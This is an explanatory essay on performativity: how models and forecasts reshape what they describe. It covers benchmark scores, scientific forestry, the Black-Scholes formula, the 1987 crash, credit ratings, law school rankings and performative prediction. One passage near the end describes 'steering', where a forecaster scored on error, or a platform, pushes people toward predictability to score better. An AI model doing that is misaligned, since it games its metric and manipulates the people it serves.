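Flawed benchmarks have nevertheless tracked large improvements. When SWE-bench appeared in 2023, the best model its creators tested solved about 2 percent of the original, larger set of problems. Scores have since reached around 80 percent on the verified set. Bad tests can't explain that rise, because they hold scores down. Clearer problems and remembered solutions explain some of it, but models could also solve 23 percent of the harder problems in SWE-bench Pro. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is still more than a hundred times the few minutes it estimated for GPT-4, released in 2023.

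Landgrebe and Smith use the audits to argue that benchmark scores are not evidence of general intelligence, which they consider mathematically impossible for a machine. Yet they acknowledge in a footnote that language models are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output. Benchmark scores can be good evidence that models write much better code than they did three years ago, even if they are poor evidence of general intelligence.

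A small difference in scores may not reflect a difference in ability. A model that scores 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified solves only ten more of the 500 problems than one that scores 78 percent. Chance alone typically moves a score on that many problems by nearly two points, and a handful of memorized solutions could account for the rest of the gap.

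## Can a model change the world until the world fits it?

Yes, people who act on a model can change the thing it describes until its predictions come true, at least for a while and in the respects the model covers. In many of the cases so far, the opposite happened, and a measure became less accurate once people relied on it. "Performativity" covers both effects. The word goes back to the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that someone who says "I do" at a wedding is entering into a marriage, not reporting on one.

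A timber table or a pricing formula cannot change the world by itself. In *Counterperformativity*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and the literary theorist Alice Bamford stress that models affect markets only through ordinary causes, such as traders who use them to decide what to buy. Anyone who claims that a model made itself true therefore has to show that people used it, and that nothing else brought the world into line with it. The evidence supports a more limited claim than Baudrillard's view that models now produce reality outright.

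### Forests planted to suit the tables

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared a wood shortage and wanted a predictable income from the state forests. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* describes how they learned to count their trees. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann's assistants walked side by side through a sample plot with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and marked every tree with a nail of the matching colour. If they set out with 200 nails of one colour and came back with 140, the plot held 60 trees of that size.

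Mathematicians then calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree (*Normalbaum*) of each size contained. They drew up tables of how such trees would grow, which a forester could use to estimate a whole forest's yield from his office. The tables omitted nearly everything else that people used a forest for, including grazing, fruit, medicinal bark and leaves to feed cattle in winter.

Until then, the tables had only simplified the forest. But real forests were untidy and hard to estimate, so foresters began to replace them with forests that suited the tables. They cleared the undergrowth and planted trees of one species and age in straight rows. About three quarters of the old forest had been broadleaf species, and much of it was replaced by Norway spruce and Scots pine. The new forests never fully matched the tables, because storms and insects damaged the trees and villagers kept gathering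 firewood.

The first planting was a great success by the foresters' own standard. It produced more usable wood and more money, and because a crop could take 80 years to mature, the success lasted a long time. Scott says the damage became obvious only after the second crop of conifers. He quotes an estimate that two or three generations of pure spruce reduced production by 20 to 30 percent. In his account, the first crop had benefited from soil that the old mixed forest had built up.

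Forest scientists dispute how widespread this decline was. Evans, in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry* (1997), traces the alarm to a 1923 report on spruce in Saxony and says that much of the trouble came from planting spruce on unsuitable sites. According to FAO's *Evidence of productivity changes*, later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem, and European forests now generally grow faster than 50 years earlier. However, extra carbon dioxide and nitrogen from the air also speed up growth and could hide some damage to the soil.

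Evidence from other countries suggests that planting a single species does not in itself exhaust the soil. In the Usutu forest in Swaziland, Evans measured successive crops of one pine species on the same plots. On the soils that cover most of the forest, the third crop held about 6 percent more wood than the second. In South Australia, the second crop of another pine fell short of the first by about 30 percent, but foresters reversed the decline by controlling weeds and leaving more organic matter on the ground.

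Historians have argued since the 1980s about whether the wood shortage in Scott's story, which justified the new forestry, was as severe as officials claimed. Scott also links the decline to the word *Waldsterben* (forest death), but that word became famous in the 1980s in a debate mainly about air pollution. His point about fragility is better supported. A pest that specialises in spruce can spread much further in a forest of only spruce, and after the drought of 2018 bark beetles killed spruce across large areas of Germany.

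The foresters could make the trees match the tables, but soil, insects and weather still affected the trees, whether or not the tables included these factors. The villagers lost their grazing and medicines even where the spruce grew well, so their loss does not depend on the dispute over yields.

### The option formula

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what such an option should cost, and Robert C. Merton put its derivation into roughly its present form. The formula uses the share's current price, the fixed price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility, which is how much its price fluctuates. Traders can look up all of these except the volatility.

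Suppose a share costs $100, the option allows its holder to buy it for $100 at the end of a year, and the interest rate is zero. At a volatility of 20 percent a year, the formula gives $7.97 for the option, and at 30 percent it gives $11.92. Traders can also work backwards. If the option sells for $11.92, its "implied volatility" is 30 percent. Volatility is a property of the share, so the main test of the formula was whether all options on the same share with the same expiry date had the same implied volatility, whatever their fixed price.

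At first the formula fitted market prices badly. On 26 April 1973, when the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened, the trader Mathew Gladstein found options cost 30 to 40 percent more than the formula implied. He called Scholes and told him, "Your model is a joke." Scholes and Merton checked their work and said the market was wrong, so Gladstein asked his bank for more money to sell overpriced options.

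MacKenzie's *An Equation and its Worlds* (2003) reports that by the late 1970s, the differences between market prices and those given by the Black-Scholes formula had become too small to matter economically. One reason was that traders used the formula to find bargains. Black sold them sheets of calculated prices, with instructions for finding two options on the same share that had different implied volatilities. Traders bought the cheaper option and sold the more expensive one, which raised the low price and lowered the high one, bringing both closer to the formula's prices.

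The formula also helped create the conditions it assumed. For example, it assumes unrestricted borrowing, but American rules stopped investors from buying shares entirely on credit. Regulators later let professional option dealers do so, provided they held roughly the number of shares needed to offset their risk according to the formula. A lawyer for the exchange said the theory removed the suspicion that options were gambling.

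One of the two main rival explanations for the improved fit is that the new exchange was responsible. Before 1973, brokers had sold options informally to customers who could hardly compare prices, and the exchange let professionals compete over standard contracts. MacKenzie and Bamford admit that nobody can say how much of the fall in prices came from the formula and how much from this competition. But the exchange alone did not produce a good fit at once. Scholes's student Dan Galai found that early prices in Chicago were even further from the formula than prices in the old New York market had been.

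The other explanation is that the formula was correct and traders took a few years to learn it. MacKenzie replies that the fit got worse again after the stock market crash of October 1987, but a formula could describe one period correctly and fail when conditions change. A stronger argument is that traders and the formula may have made the same mistake. The formula assumes that huge one-day falls practically never happen, and before the crash option prices made little allowance for them either. If the danger was there all along, this shared error is better evidence of copying than a shared right answer would be, although traders could have been complacent about crashes without being influenced by the formula.

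### How a model can undermine itself

MacKenzie and Bamford use "counterperformativity" for cases where people's use of a model makes the world less like it. A model that merely fails to shape the world doesn't qualify.

Their main example is portfolio insurance, a method of limiting losses that grew popular in the 1980s. The theory behind the formula shows how an investor can imitate an option by continually adjusting the number of shares she holds. Suppose she owns 1,000 shares at $100 each and wants to guarantee a price of $100 in a year. With zero interest and 20 percent volatility, she has to sell about 460 shares immediately. If the price drops at once to $90, she has to raise her total sales to 665 shares. If it drops to $80, the total rises to 845.

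One investor can use portfolio insurance without affecting the market. When many use it, a fall in prices makes them all sell, which pushes prices down further and makes them sell again. On 19 October 1987, the main stock futures that portfolio insurers traded fell 29 percent. Under the formula's assumptions, the probability of such a fall was about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Nobody knows how much of the crash was due to portfolio insurance, and MacKenzie and Bamford call the crash counterperformative only to the extent that these sales made it worse.

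Since the crash, options that protect against a large fall have cost more than the formula implies, and the equal implied volatilities of the early 1980s have not returned. MacKenzie reports that the extra cost is too large to reflect only the greater frequency of extreme days. He suggests that the extra cost also protects the options market against another near-collapse.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 is a different kind of example, because people exploited a model. Credit-rating agencies gave banks the software they used to rate bundles of loans, so banks could search for the bundle with the highest return that would still earn a high rating. Since risky borrowers pay more interest, this was practically a search for the riskiest loans that the software would accept. Default rates on securities backed by risky mortgages were around a hundred times what one agency had assumed in 2006. MacKenzie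 and Bamford think that the assumptions were defensible given earlier experience, and that lenders and banks made them false by exploiting them. This is also an adversarial case of Goodhart's law.

### Law schools and their ranking

*U.S. News & World Report* ranks nearly every accredited American law school on one list. Its formula combines surveys of reputation with figures such as students' entrance scores and graduates' employment. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder argued in 2007 that the list had changed the schools it ranked, partly through self-fulfilling prophecy. A school that drops a few places attracts weaker applicants, and people who know little about it may rate it lower in the next survey, so a difference that began as noise can become real.

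The other mechanism was commensuration, which means expressing different qualities as amounts on one scale. A school that trains lawyers for poor rural counties and one that supplies large corporate firms have different purposes, but the list ranks one above the other. *Law schools try to bend published rankings, study finds*, in the Spokane Journal of Business, reports the two sociologists' finding that schools with a public-service mission had to compromise it or lose their standing as good law schools.

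Schools studied the formula to find which figures they could change. Because it used the median entrance score, a scholarship did more for a school's rank if it attracted someone above the median than if it went to a needier applicant below it. An applicant one point below the median counted against the school as much as one 20 points below. Some schools moved applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, which the formula left out for many years. ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says* describes a later article by Sauder and Espeland, based on interviews with 137 administrators and faculty members. The researchers found that most schools had adopted strategies to influence their rank, and that many were spending heavily in a kind of arms race.

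Interviews are good evidence of how administrators explained their decisions, but weaker evidence of how schools would have developed without the ranking, since law schools competed for strong students before it existed. Administrators may also prefer to blame a magazine for choices they would have made anyway. The ranking also gave applicants without lawyers in the family some of the information that others got from relatives.

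In November 2022 Yale announced that it would stop supplying data to the magazine. Harvard followed the same day, and dozens of other schools did so over the next few months. They complained that the formula discouraged public-interest work and financial aid for poorer students. The magazine kept ranking them using public data, but it gave less weight to reputation and more to employment and passing the bar exam. In the next ranking, Yale tied for first place with Stanford. The boycott changed the formula more than Yale's position, and a lower-ranked school would have taken a much greater risk by joining it.

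The philosopher Ian Hacking called such exchanges between a classification and the people it describes "looping effects". Unlike quarks, people learn how experts classify them and change in response, so the experts have to revise the classification. One of his examples was multiple personality disorder. In the early 1970s, patients with the diagnosis typically showed two or three personalities, but by Hacking's account the average reached 17 within about a decade.

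### A forecast that makes itself right

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that nobody could forecast an economy reliably, because people would act on any authoritative forecast and so change the outcome. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that if the outcome stays within fixed limits and depends on the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will come true even after it is published (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

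Suppose weekly demand for a product would average 10 units if nobody forecast it. Publishing a forecast raises demand by half the forecast, because shops stock and advertise what they expect to sell. Average demand is therefore 10 + 0.5 × the forecast. An analyst unaware of this effect first forecasts 10, the historical average, and then always forecasts the latest outcome.

| Round | Forecast | Average outcome | Error |
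|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 19.375 | 0.625 |
| Eventually | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The error halves each time, and the forecast settles at 20, where it is exactly right on average. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of this process for machine-learning models, which developers routinely retrain on new data. They call a model performatively stable if it best fits the data that its own use produces. The forecast of 20 is stable in this sense.

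They also proved that retraining is sure to reach a stable model when *ε* < *γ*/*β*. Here *ε* is how much the data move when the model changes, *γ* is how sharply the error measure curves around the best model, and *β* is how strongly its slope responds to changes in the data. Each round then shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most *εβ*/*γ* times its previous value. In the demand example, with squared error, *γ* and *β* are equal and *ε* is one half, which is why the gap halves.

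Retraining can fail to find a forecast that would come true. Suppose a road's travel time in minutes is 50 − 1.5 × the forecast, because drivers crowd onto any route that looks quick. A forecast of 20 minutes would be correct. But an analyst who starts at 19 and uses each observed time as the next forecast will see 21.5 minutes, then 17.75, then about 23.4, with the error growing each time. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the route recommended as fastest becomes congested because people follow the advice. It also denies that performative prediction is merely a restatement of Goodhart's law. One difference is that the demand forecast became more accurate as people relied on it.

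### What accuracy no longer proves

An analyst who arrives after the forecast has settled at 20 will find a perfect record. She would find the same record if demand averaged 20 regardless of the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data people collect under a stable model never contradict it. To find out whether the forecast affects demand, the analyst would have to publish a different one. If she published 16, demand would average 18 where forecasts influence it and 20 where they don't.

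In the early rounds, a forecast of 10 led to demand of 15, and a forecast of 15 led to demand of 17.5. Those two results are enough to work out that demand would average 10 without any forecast, but only if nothing else changed between rounds. In Chicago, many other things changed. The formula and the exchange appeared within weeks of each other, so price records can't fully separate their effects.

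When a forecast affects the outcome, several different forecasts could each come true, so accuracy can't show which is best. Suppose a school estimates that each pupil in a group has an 80 percent chance of failing, their teachers give up on them, and 80 percent fail. If the school had put the chance at 20 percent, the teachers would have persisted and 20 percent would have failed. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an efficient method can always produce accurate social predictions, however they affect people, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

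A forecaster can also gain by pushing the world in a direction that is easier to predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. Suppose that in the demand example higher forecasts also make demand steadier, so that its variance is 40 minus the forecast. A forecast of 20 is right on average, and its mean squared error is 20. A forecast of 22 leads to average demand of 21, so it is too high by 1, but the variance falls to 18 and the mean squared error to 19. If an employer judges the forecaster only by that error, the forecaster does better by publishing 22, even though it is slightly wrong. An online platform can do the same on a larger scale by showing people what it predicts they will watch until their tastes become more predictable.

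### When changing the world is the point

Some models are useful only because people make them come true. A banknote has value because people expect others to accept it. This expectation is correct because people share it, and it doesn't misrepresent an earlier value because the note had none. A rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can come true in much the same way if enough depositors rush to withdraw their money, but this change is a loss because people would rather have kept the working bank.

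Standards are often worth having even though they replace existing practices. In eighteenth-century France, a *pinte* was 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 litres in Précy-sous-Thil. Scott describes how local lords could exploit this variety, for example by lending grain in small baskets and demanding repayment in larger ones. When a state makes everyone use the same litre, it changes the world to fit a definition, but it also helps protect peasants from this kind of exploitation.

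Uniform measures also leave out things that matter locally. French farmers often measured land by the days of work it needed, and a steep, stony field might take twice as long to plough as a level one of the same area. A land register in hectares doesn't record this difference, but it doesn't change the land either, and the farmer still knows how long the field takes to plough. A forester who felled a mixed wood to suit his tables, however, removed the things the tables had left out. Restoring them would have taken generations, and for most of the first 80 years he saw no reason in his accounts to try.

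People sometimes use a model in the hope that it will not come true. The Options Clearing Corporation stands between the buyer and seller of every option traded on an American exchange, and organised trading would collapse if the corporation failed. MacKenzie was surprised to find it using models that most financial economists had abandoned decades earlier, in which extreme price movements are far more common than under a bell curve. According to MacKenzie and Bamford, the corporation adopted these models to make the kind of world they describe less likely. The models helped it set the deposits that trading firms must keep with it, and larger deposits make it less likely that one firm's losses will bankrupt the next. If no such chain of bankruptcies occurs, the models may have overstated the danger, or the deposits may have worked.
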